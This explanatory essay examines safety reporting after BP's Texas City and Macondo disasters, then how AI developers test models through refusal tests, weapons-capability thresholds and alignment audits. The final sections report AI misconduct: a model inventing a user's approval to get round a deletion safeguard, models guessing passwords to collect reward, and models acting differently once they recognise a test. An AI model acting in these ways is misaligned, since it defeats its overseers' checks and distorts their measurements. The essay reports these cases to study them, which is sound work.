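### What reached the chief executive and the board

BP's safety policy required the head of each business unit, such as a refinery, to report every year to the group chief executive. In practice, the staff of the vice-president for refining merged the refineries' reports into one. Managers in refining and marketing then used it to write a report for the chief executive. The vice-president's staff also compiled a company-wide report for the board committee that dealt with safety.

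The report to the chief executive for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety across refining and marketing but did not mention the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. The CSB found that the reports to the board omitted the accidents too. Browne and the directors may have heard about the deaths in other ways, and the chief executive of refining and marketing knew about them. But the annual reports gave readers no reason to single out Texas City.

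The Baker Panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It faulted the board for not making sure that managers had an effective system in place, though it judged the directors by best practice, not by their legal duties. The CSB went further and concluded that neither the chief executive nor the board had exercised effective oversight of safety.

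The directors depended on managers to tell them what mattered. No independent director had a background in refinery operations and process safety, and in 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that BP appoint a director who did. BP instead hired an outside adviser, Duane Wilson, who had served on the Baker Panel. It also set up a senior committee on operational risk and began sending process safety indicators to the board's safety committee every quarter. BP still had no such director when the Macondo well blew out in 2010, according to the CSB.

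The appointment probably would not have prevented the blowout. The CSB had asked for an expert on refineries, not wells, and no independent member of the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling either. Even a drilling expert on the board would have seen quarterly summaries, not the pressure readings from one rig. The expert might have asked why the indicators included so little information about wells, but that would have been a much smaller benefit.

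BP's leaders also chose which figures to present as success. In the annual report for 2009, issued before the blowout, chief executive Tony Hayward cited a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate. He also cited a 90 per cent fall since 2005 in major incidents in refining and marketing, so BP had started to publicise a measure closer to process safety. But the CSB pointed out that shareholders could not tell how many incidents there had been, and the report had no leading indicators for process safety.

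Transocean's board seems to have given safety even less time. Its health, safety and environment committee met once in 2010, the year of the blowout, while its audit committee met 17 times.

### The executives' visit to the rig

On 20 April 2010, two managers from BP and two from Transocean flew out to the Deepwater Horizon to congratulate the crew, which had gone seven years without a lost-time incident. All four managers had long experience of drilling.

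Andrew Hopkins found in *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011) that the visitors concentrated on personal safety. They talked to the crew about hazards such as slips, and one of them checked whether safety harness inspections were up to date. They did not set out to check how the crew was controlling the well, although a loss of well control was the main danger on the rig and they had the expertise to ask about it.

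On their tour, they entered the drillers' cabin while the crew was discussing the confusing results of a pressure test, which was meant to show whether the cement had sealed the well. One of the Transocean managers sensed the confusion and suggested that the group move on and leave the rig's senior staff behind to help. He later asked the rig's manager how the test had gone and got a thumbs-up.

Hopkins argues that the visitors should have used the tour to check the most important safeguards, and that better questions might have exposed the mistake. He also thinks they held back because they did not want to undermine the people in charge of the rig. But there was a good reason to leave, since a crowd of senior visitors can distract a crew from a critical test. A polite question afterwards was unlikely to help because the crew believed the test had succeeded, so the visitors would have had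 to look at the readings themselves and disagree.

The visit is good evidence of what experienced managers thought a safety tour was for. It is weaker evidence that a different tour would have prevented the blowout, because a BP engineer questioned the readings that evening and the work continued.

### The 2014 ruling

That engineer, Mark Hafle, was in Houston. He told Donald Vidrine, BP's senior representative on the rig, that the test could not be considered successful with such inconsistent pressures. Their call ended at 9.02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer. There was enough time to stop and repeat the test, but Vidrine let the crew continue replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater. Hafle did not press the point or check the readings on his own computer.

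The call was central to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). Judge Barbier, who tried the case without a jury, found that both men had been reckless and that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. He held BP to a high standard of care because the company had classed Macondo as one of about five higher-risk wells among the roughly 20 it was drilling in deep water.

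He divided the fault as follows:

| Company | Share of fault | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 67% | Reckless |
| Transocean | 30% | Negligent |
| Halliburton | 3% | Negligent |

Transocean's crew missed signs that the well was flowing and responded badly once they noticed. Barbier assigned Transocean a smaller share of the fault than BP because the crew had little time to react to a situation BP had created, while BP made its mistakes over a longer period and could have considered its choices.

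Gross negligence raised the maximum fine under the Clean Water Act from $1,100 to at least $4,000 for each barrel spilled. BP argued that the term requires a person to know about a danger and go ahead regardless, while the government argued that an extreme lapse in care is enough. Barbier agreed with the government, but he also found that BP's conduct met the company's own definition. According to ABA Journal's *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules*, BP said the evidence did not support the finding. In November 2014, Barbier refused BP's request to amend the findings or hold a new trial, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015).

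The ruling did not judge BP's top management. When Barbier divided the fault, he used "BP" to mean two subsidiaries, not the parent company. He held that a company is liable under the Clean Water Act for the gross negligence of its employees, so he did not need to decide whether any manager had approved what Vidrine and Hafle did.

Barbier did have to consider corporate policy when deciding on punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The appeals court above him generally allows them only if the reckless conduct came from company policy or involved an official who sets policy, and he found that neither was true. He thought the employees' conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages. He also saw merit in the argument that BP itself was the wrongdoer because it had entrusted these employees with such a critical decision. But he concluded that precedent did not allow him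 to award the damages.

Barbier also found that BP had a process safety management system that applied to the rig, and that the evidence had not shown it to be defective or a cause of the blowout. The CSB was more critical in 2016, noting that BP was still introducing its new management system while it planned and drilled Macondo. The CSB was comparing BP's policies with its practice, while Barbier was deciding whether the parties had proved at trial that a defective system caused the accident, so his finding does not mean that the system worked well.

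He found out more about middle management. John Guide, who led BP's well team from Houston, decided to run the steel casing with 6 centralisers instead of 21 and to skip a test of the cement. Guide sometimes discussed such decisions with colleagues and sometimes made them more or less alone.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

One explanation is that major accidents are too rare for companies to learn from experience. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested studying each rare event in great detail and learning from near misses as well as accidents. They also recognised that people can read a near miss in two ways. A pilot's narrow escape from a collision is evidence that collisions are a real danger, but also that pilots can avoid them.

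At Texas City, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in most start-ups without causing a disaster, so operators could have come to believe that a high level was harmless. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager warned other managers that process safety was easy to ignore because accidents were serious but infrequent.

Warnings about rare events can also be too general to be useful. BP's auditors found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of the 35 business units, or 80 per cent. Suppose that every unit heading for a disaster has such problems. Then, for a unit picked at random:

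P(disaster, given problems) = P(disaster) ÷ 0.8

Learning that a unit had these problems would therefore raise its estimated risk by only a quarter. An executive could not have used this finding to tell which of the 28 units was about to have an accident.

BP had specific evidence of the risk at Texas City. The refinery accounted for an outsized share of the losses from process safety accidents, and it was ranked as high risk in September 2004. BP also had near misses and smaller accidents to learn from, which March, Sproull and Tamuz recommend studying. The rarity of major accidents may still explain why an improving injury rate was so reassuring.

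Another explanation is that companies drift towards accidents without anyone choosing to. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, set out this view in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe. People soon notice if they overspend or fall behind schedule, but they may not notice that they have weakened one safety barrier among several. Eventually someone makes an ordinary mistake after other people have weakened the remaining barriers, and an accident follows.

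This fits the decline of Texas City, where consultants who studied the budgets in 2002 found that people accepted cost cuts without challenge and did not speak up when the cuts compromised the plant. It also fits Macondo, where BP's engineers made one risky choice after another and then relied on a single pressure test to show that the well was sealed.

However, drift is most dangerous when nobody notices it, and people at Texas City noticed it and told their superiors. Rasmussen's theory therefore explains how the refinery became dangerous better than it explains why executives left it that way. The theory is also easy to apply with hindsight, since almost every company is under pressure to cut costs and most do not have a disaster. A useful account has to include resistance to that pressure, such as the BP refinery manager's refusal to make the full 25 per cent cut in 1999.

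Hopkins puts more weight on who reports to whom and what the company rewards. *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, a summary of his work, quotes his view that changing how people think is "nigh impossible". He would rather set up structures that check whether people follow procedures. His example is seat belts, which many drivers ignored during publicity campaigns but began to wear once they faced fines. He argues that before the Macondo blowout, BP had scattered its safety experts across the company, where they had little power and answered to commercial managers.

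Before its 1999 merger with BP, Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice-president and issued detailed standards. After the merger, BP broke up this structure, which saved money, and partly replaced it with voluntary committees. The Baker Panel concluded that BP's organisation had left it with "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions.

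One good objection to Hopkins's argument is that Amoco's central group was in place for most of the decade in which Texas City's budgets fell sharply, so a central structure did not protect the refinery. Another is that Cherry Point had a much stronger culture than Texas City although both belonged to the same decentralised company, so local habits and history must matter too. Hopkins could answer that Cherry Point still fell behind on its relief valve tests, and that an independent engineer with the power to insist on them might have kept them on schedule.

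His argument explains the executives' behaviour better than it explains the differences between refineries. The process safety figures for Texas City did reach a meeting of BP's refining leaders six months before the explosion. But the staff who produced those figures did not control the budget, and the managers who controlled it had contracts that rewarded them for lower costs and fewer injuries.

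## What changed after each accident

BP promised extensive reforms after Texas City, but it had applied few of them at the Macondo well by April 2010. BP's yearly count of serious leaks has since fallen by about 90 per cent, partly because it sold plants. But in 2022 two workers died in a fire at a refinery that the Baker Panel had examined.

### The Baker Panel's recommendations

In January 2007 the panel made ten recommendations, which in brief were:

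1. Directors and executives should lead on process safety and show that they mean it.
2. BP should have a single, comprehensive system for finding and reducing process safety risks.
3. Everyone from executives to contractors should know enough about process safety for their job.
4. Each US refinery should develop an open and trusting process safety culture.
5. BP should define what it expects of managers on process safety and hold them to it.
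6. Refinery managers should get better expert support.
7. BP should develop leading and lagging indicators for process safety.
8. It should improve its process safety audits.
9. The board should monitor progress, with an independent monitor for at least five years.
10. BP should aim to become an industry leader in process safety.

BP agreed to adopt the Baker panel's recommendations after Texas City. It hired Duane Wilson, a former panel member, as an adviser, and he became the independent monitor. His job covered BP's five US refineries. BP appointed an independent expert to check on its wells only after the Macondo blowout.

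Progress was slow even at Texas City. In 2009 OSHA proposed a second penalty there, about four times the record fine of 2005, mainly because BP had not fixed everything it had promised to fix. BP contested the penalty and later settled.

### Why the new system did not reach Macondo

The second recommendation led to the biggest change, a new Operating Management System (OMS) that replaced BP's company-wide safety rules in 2008. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, reports to corporate leaders under the old rules had focused on personal safety. OMS required each operation to keep a register of its risks with specific measures for reducing them, update the register every year, and check its own practice against company standards.

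By 2009 BP was describing the rollout of its Operating Management System (OMS) as 80 per cent complete. It officially introduced OMS in the Gulf of Mexico that December, but the drilling department there was only beginning to use it in 2010. BP's senior representatives on the rigs had their first training in the related drilling rules on 14 and 15 April 2010, days before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

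BP therefore planned Macondo with a method from 2001 that was mainly about drilling efficiently. Under this method, a risk was anything uncertain that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". The planning team rated the cost of losing control of the well as medium, at $1 million to $3 million, because it considered a ruined hole and not a blowout. For a medium risk, the method called for more precautions only "where cost beneficial", and the team proposed none. The blowout eventually cost BP about $65 billion, more than 20,000 times the team's upper estimate.

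BP also had a procedure for rare disasters, the Major Accident Risk process. Engineers were supposed to estimate how likely each disaster was and how bad it would be, then check the barriers against it. In January 2010 BP identified blowouts as one of its two greatest major-accident risks in Gulf drilling and classified the Deepwater Horizon as high-risk. But the CSB found that BP never did this analysis for the Deepwater Horizon or any other hired rig. The action plans covered only rigs that BP owned, and it owned only one in the Gulf.

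A joint study with Transocean might have turned up the useful findings in the company's 2009 report. Transocean counted six cases in the previous year in which a riser had unloaded, meaning that gas rising through it had pushed out the drilling mud. The company advised crews to treat every warning sign as a kick and shut the well quickly.

In May 2008, managers in BP's Gulf drilling department saw a proposal to agree with contractors on who was responsible for each barrier, but there is little evidence that anyone pursued it. When BP amended its contract with Transocean in September 2009, it included the safety rules that OMS had replaced the year before. The contract also listed some process safety requirements, but these were not due to apply until September 2010, five months after the blowout.

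Macondo is a poor test of BP's Operating Management System (OMS) because BP had barely begun to apply it there. The accident is better evidence of how slowly such a reform can spread, since five years after Texas City, OMS had not changed how BP planned one of its riskiest wells. Faster adoption might not have prevented the blowout, because BP's representative on the rig disregarded an engineer's doubts about the pressure test and might have disregarded a new procedure too.

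### New rules offshore

Transocean had more rigorous ways of assessing major hazards than the one it used on the Deepwater Horizon. It told investigators that it had not used them because US regulations did not require them. Its 2004 assessment of the rig rated a blowout as unlikely because the rig had never had one. Under the rating scheme, Transocean would rate the likelihood of a blowout as medium or higher only if the rig had already had one.

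After the Deepwater Horizon accident, the federal government replaced the offshore regulator and tightened the rules. The new regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), dates from 2011, according to its *2014 Annual Report*. Offshore well operators now had to have a safety and environmental management system. A Well Control Rule followed in 2016, which BSEE said brought together recommendations from the Macondo inquiries on subjects such as blowout preventers, cementing and kick detection. The government loosened parts of this rule in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023.

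In 2016 the CSB still saw large gaps in the rule on management systems. The rule did not apply directly to contractors or make clear which company had to manage which hazard. It also did not require companies to show that they had reduced their risks as far as was reasonably practicable, which British regulators do require. It would not have required BP to study the Deepwater Horizon rig.

Stricter regulation does not solve the contractor problem by itself. In 2012 and 2013, regulators from five North Sea countries audited 11 rigs and found that the documents meant to reconcile the safety systems of operators and drilling contractors were still unclear about who did what.

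### New standards onshore

The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, lists what the board counts as progress, mostly standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API). Companies that follow them keep lightweight wooden trailers out of hazardous areas, and use flares or other safer designs instead of open vents where a vapour cloud could explode. Another standard limits working hours. Before the Texas City explosion, some people in key jobs had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row.

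The CSB has closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City as successful. That count records how organisations responded and can't show how many accidents they avoided. The trailer standard is the easiest to credit with saving lives, because distance protects people whatever causes an explosion. A refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractor trailers off the site years before it exploded in 2018, and nobody died. An operator close to the blast was inside a thick-walled control room and thought it had been worth the money.

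The recommendation still open is the one most relevant to the budget cuts at Texas City. The CSB asked OSHA to require companies to review beforehand how mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts would affect process safety, as they already must for equipment changes. OSHA had not done so by March 2025, and the CSB classed its response as unacceptable.

### Four tiers of indicators

API published its standard on process safety indicators, Recommended Practice 754, in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. The standard has four tiers, which the table illustrates with examples from a refinery like Texas City.

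| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | The explosion of March 2005 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A small leak burns a worker, who needs treatment but no time off |
| 3 | Demands on safeguards that do not end in a Tier 1 or 2 release | Liquid rises above a tower's safe limit but stays inside |
| 4 | How well people maintain the safeguards | The share of relief valve tests that are overdue |

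A release counts as Tier 1 if it seriously injures a worker, causes costly damage through fire or explosion, affects the community, or exceeds a set quantity. A large gas leak that blows away harmlessly is therefore included, even though it does not affect the injury rate. The tiers form a pyramid like Heinrich's triangle, but every level covers the same kind of hazard.

API intended Tiers 1 and 2 for public reporting and Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each plant. As a result, outsiders can learn how many serious leaks a company had last year but usually not how many of its relief valves are overdue for a test. The standard covers refineries and petrochemical plants but not drilling. Even if it did cover drilling, a kick that a crew brings under control would not appear in the public tiers, because it releases nothing.

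In barrier monitoring, engineers start from one possible accident, such as a blowout, list every barrier against it and track the condition of each. They often draw this as a bowtie diagram, with the causes on the left, the accident at the knot, the consequences on the right and the barriers in between. The Norwegian oil company Statoil, now Equinor, used such a diagram to monitor its barriers.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 safety tests due in a year and 20 are overdue, giving a Tier 4 figure of 2 per cent. If three of those 20 tests are for the only three barriers against the same explosion, the plant could be in serious danger despite the low figure. A manager would notice this only by looking at those barriers together.

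Bowtie analysis takes more work than counting, and it covers only the accidents that somebody has thought of. BP's planners at Macondo were thinking about ruining the well, so they might well have drawn a bowtie diagram for that instead of for a blowout.

### BP's results since 2010

BP was already counting leaks before the Macondo blowout. It reported 658 losses of containment in 2008 and 537 in 2009, and its injury rate fell from 0.48 in 2006 to 0.34 in 2009. Neither measure is a good guide to how well a company controls its wells.

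The table shows Tier 1 and Tier 2 events for selected years. The figures come from BP's *Sustainability Report 2014* and its later reports for 2019 and 2025.

| Year | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 74 | 213 | 287 |
| 2012 | 43 | 154 | 197 |
| 2014 | 28 | 95 | 123 |
| 2016 | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| 2018 | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| 2019 | 26 | 72 | 98 |
| 2021 | 16 | 46 | 62 |
| 2022 | 17 | 33 | 50 |
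| 2024 | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| 2025 | 5 | 22 | 27 |

BP also shrank in the early years. By the end of 2012 it had announced $38 billion of asset sales in three years, largely to pay for the spill, and in 2013 it sold the Texas City refinery. Between 2010 and 2014, the volume of oil its refineries processed fell by 29 per cent and total hours worked fell by 16 per cent. Tier 1 and 2 events fell by 57 per cent over the same period, which is a fall of 40 per cent per barrel refined and 49 per cent per hour worked.

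Plant sales therefore don't seem to explain the whole improvement. But this adjustment assumes the plants BP sold were about as leaky as the ones it kept. If BP sold the leakiest ones, its count would have fallen further without the remaining plants becoming any safer.

Acquisitions make the later figures harder to compare. BP attributed the rise in 2019 mainly to assets it had recently bought. The 2025 count leaves out several recent acquisitions because BP was still integrating their safety reporting. The excluded businesses include petrol stations and solar farms, which have few process hazards, but also a biofuel business in Brazil and new shale assets in Texas.

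Drilling Contractor's *Environment, Social and Governance* (2026) highlights the fall from 62 events in 2021 to 27 in 2025, which is too large to be due to chance. Year-to-year changes are often small enough to be due to chance, including the rise in Tier 1 events from three to five in 2025. Reported oil spills also rose that year, from 96 to 110.

BP produces all these counts itself, and they now affect pay. According to BP, the numbers of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events each determined 7.5 per cent of the score for the annual bonus in 2025. At Texas City in 2004, a leak that hurt nobody had no effect on the safety part of the bonus. The new scheme is better, but it gives staff a reason to put a borderline event in a lower tier. BP's *Safety* page reports that Tier 1 events fell from nine to three in 2024 while Tier 2 events rose from 30 to 35. That could be due to good luck or better protection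 against the worst leaks. Nothing suggests that anyone misclassified an event, but outsiders cannot check.

Deaths still have little effect on BP's bonuses. Four people died while working for BP's US retail businesses in 2025, two of them while giving roadside assistance. The pay committee responded by lowering the bonus score from 1.63 to 1.59 out of 2.00, a cut of about 2.5 per cent.

The trend is fairly good evidence that BP has fewer serious leaks than it used to, even allowing for its size. OMS, the API standards and the sales all overlapped, so the trend can't show which of them caused the drop. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes. BP has not had another disaster on the scale of Macondo, but if it used to have one every ten years on average and the risk hadn't changed, it would still have had about a 20 per cent chance of going 16 years without one.

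### The Toledo fire

In September 2022, naphtha, a highly flammable liquid, overflowed from a tower at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, which BP operated. It reached a drum that normally held only vapour. Two brothers who worked at the refinery drained the drum onto the ground, apparently believing the liquid was water-based and would irritate their eyes but not catch fire. About 23,000 pounds of naphtha escaped, and the vapour ignited and killed them both.

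The refinery's control system had produced 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours that day, or one every 12 seconds, too many for operators to investigate each one. A similar problem had occurred in 2019. The operators handled it well, but BP did not add safeguards to stop it happening again. The CSB concluded that more safeguards would probably have prevented the fire.

The Toledo accident closely resembled Texas City, as both began with an overfilled tower during a start-up after maintenance. In its Toledo report, quoted in its anniversary digest, the CSB wrote that everyone in the chemical industry should know about Texas City, and it named overflowing vessels as an example of a failure that companies should prevent from recurring.

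Toledo had one of the weakest safety cultures in the Baker Panel's survey, so the fire is probably the most direct test of whether the panel's recommendations had a lasting effect. A single accident can't show that the refinery was as dangerous in 2022 as in 2006. The lack of new safeguards after the 2019 near miss is stronger evidence against BP, because learning from near misses was a large part of what it had promised.

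The fire barely shows in BP's totals. Tier 1 events rose by one in 2022, while the combined count fell from 62 to 50. An unweighted count treats a fatal fire the same as a large leak that harms nobody, a flaw similar to the one the CSB found in BP's injury rate. The 2021 edition of API's standard requires companies to weight events by severity, but BP's headline figure is still unweighted. BP sold its share of the refinery in early 2023, so its figures exclude any later events there.

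### The CSB in 2026

The CSB's future is uncertain. Ludwig (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had tried to abolish it (*Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*), and Maui News published a similar report that month (*Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*). The board was still publishing investigations in September. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes the board's report on a 2025 explosion that caused $95 million in damage at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania.

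If the CSB closed, OSHA could still fine companies, but its main job is not to investigate how budgets and boards contributed to accidents.

The deaths in Ludwig's headline occurred in May 2026, when a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026).

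## What frontier AI developers measure

BP counted injuries and leaks that had happened at its sites, whereas most of the safety figures that frontier AI developers publish come from tests they run on a model before releasing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report the results in a document published with each major release, usually called a system card or model card.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is a detailed example that runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

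### Tests for everyday harms

The simplest test is to send the model requests it should refuse. Anthropic uses prompts on 16 subjects in seven languages and reports the share of answers that gave no help with the harmful request. It also sends harmless questions on sensitive subjects and counts refusals, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which another AI model plays a user who gradually pushes towards something harmful. The table shows the percentage of acceptable results. The first column is for the model alone, as outside software developers receive it, and the second is for Anthropic's chat service, where the company adds standing safety instructions.

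| Test of Fable 5.1 | Model alone | Anthropic's chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all subjects | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Single requests about suicide and self-harm | 99.3 | 100 |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60 | 94 |
| Long conversations about child safety | 84 | 100 |
| Long conversations about elections | 90 | 88 |

The model alone failed on about 53 of every 1,000 single harmful requests, compared with 5 in the chat service. A company that builds its own product on Claude therefore can't rely on the chat service figures in the second column unless it adds similar protections.

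On its own, the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. Some of the failures are debatable. In one case, the model refused to give an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and marks many such answers as failures, even when they discourage drug use.

Fable 5.1's score of 60 per cent on self-harm has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Four other recent Claude models scored between 54 and 69 per cent, so the test can't show whether it is better or worse than the others. Anthropic's staff also read the conversations and noticed that the model sometimes accepted self-harm as a way of coping. The company changed the chat service's instructions before launch to discourage this.

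These tests count answers, so they can't show how many users in a crisis got a bad answer or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

OpenAI has published some figures from real use, including an estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not measure how many of them received a good answer.

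Google DeepMind's published figures are harder to interpret. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gives content safety results as percentage changes from the previous model, so readers can see whether the new model improved but not how often it fails.

### Capability thresholds

Developers have no catastrophes to count, so they test what a model could help someone do. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

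- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, partly because it can't confidently rule this out. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

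Automated tests are most useful for the lower threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. In another test, the model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and would not alert the companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

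Once a model has passed a test, the test can't show much about how dangerous the next model is. Anthropic has had this problem with its tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Recent models beat the highest human scores on many of these tests, and the company didn't run them on Mythos 5.1.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision on CB-2 therefore depends heavily on human judgment. In one exercise, experts planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, which meant it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. Nobody gave it a 4, which would have meant it was comparable to a world-leading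 expert. The panel was too small and too divided to measure small differences between models.

In a second exercise, five teams used the model and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist plan scored higher than one specialist team's plan on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This counts against its decision, because CB-2 is about whether a model can replace rare experts. However, the teams only had to write a plan, and making a weapon also takes laboratory work, which a plan may describe incorrectly.

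### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Teams again had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem, this time on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new.

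Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but had two complaints, one of which was that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. This complaint seems right, because the estimate of time saved had nearly doubled from one model to another and outsiders could not tell whether 15 days was close to the limit or far below it.

Anthropic could reply that no single number can capture how complicated it is to develop a weapon. In September it had instead listed the weaknesses that it thought ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Outsiders can check whether another model has the same weaknesses, and if it doesn't, the same decision would be hard to defend. But it takes an expert to judge whether an idea is original, and experts disagree.

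Each model is a modest improvement on the last, but Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and that one model will then be a step change. He wrote that he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

Anthropic's findings give some support to this. It reported in September that better prompts and software tools partly corrected the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1, although the lack of original ideas remained. A test before release covers only the methods the testers thought of. In its discussion of misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

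A more direct way to measure the danger is to watch people use a model in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, or roughly four people against five.

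The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The trial also shows why developers can't replace their other tests with trials like it. It ran in the summer of 2025, and its results came out the following February. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months in 2026, so the next model would probably have come out before a trial of the last one ended. A trial with novices is relevant to CB-1, but testing CB-2 in the same way would mean asking skilled scientists to develop something close to a new weapon.

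Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Because Anthropic had given a number, outsiders could compare it with an independent estimate. Anthropic left many of its own leading indicators of this acceleration out of the public version of its report because it considers them sensitive.

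Companies sometimes act before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stronger biology safeguards than its weaker models had, though it had decided that neither had reached CB-2. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that developers are making many decisions in this range below the threshold and should set warning levels there, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model removes. Google DeepMind already uses alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches one of its critical levels.

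### Alignment assessments

Capability tests measure what a model can do for its users, while alignment assessments look for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as lying, cheating on tasks or getting around its restrictions.

The broadest part of Anthropic's assessment is an automated audit, in which one AI model puts the model under test into about 4,100 simulated situations and another scores its behaviour on several dozen scales. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall but better than Mythos 5. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which situations Anthropic chose to include.

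Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the models. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to complete a task. In one case, the model needed the user's approval for an operation that would delete data, and it made up a quotation from the user giving that approval.

Checks during training found a more common problem. Some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. In a separate test Anthropic built for this, every Claude model it tried guessed at passwords in every run. The company then checked all the training tasks of this type, found that about half rewarded cheating or left room for it, and removed them from future training until it could fix them. These measurements were useful because they revealed a cause that Anthropic could correct.

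Anthropic acknowledges that its own alignment tests missed several recent incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, and that outside evaluators caught them. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. It now rates the risk as low, citing those incidents.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out, just as ten years without an accident can't rule out a rare disaster. If 4,100 independent tests find no case of some behaviour, its rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400 at 95 per cent confidence, or roughly 700 times in a million conversations. Anthropic designs its simulations to provoke bad behaviour, which helps, but the company regards this limit as inherent in behavioural tests.

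### Models that recognise tests

A longer or better-designed audit would still have a problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test:

measured rate = (share of tests recognised × rate when recognised) + (share not recognised × rate when not recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 8.2 per cent. If a later version recognises 80 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8 per cent, although its behaviour in real use may not have improved.

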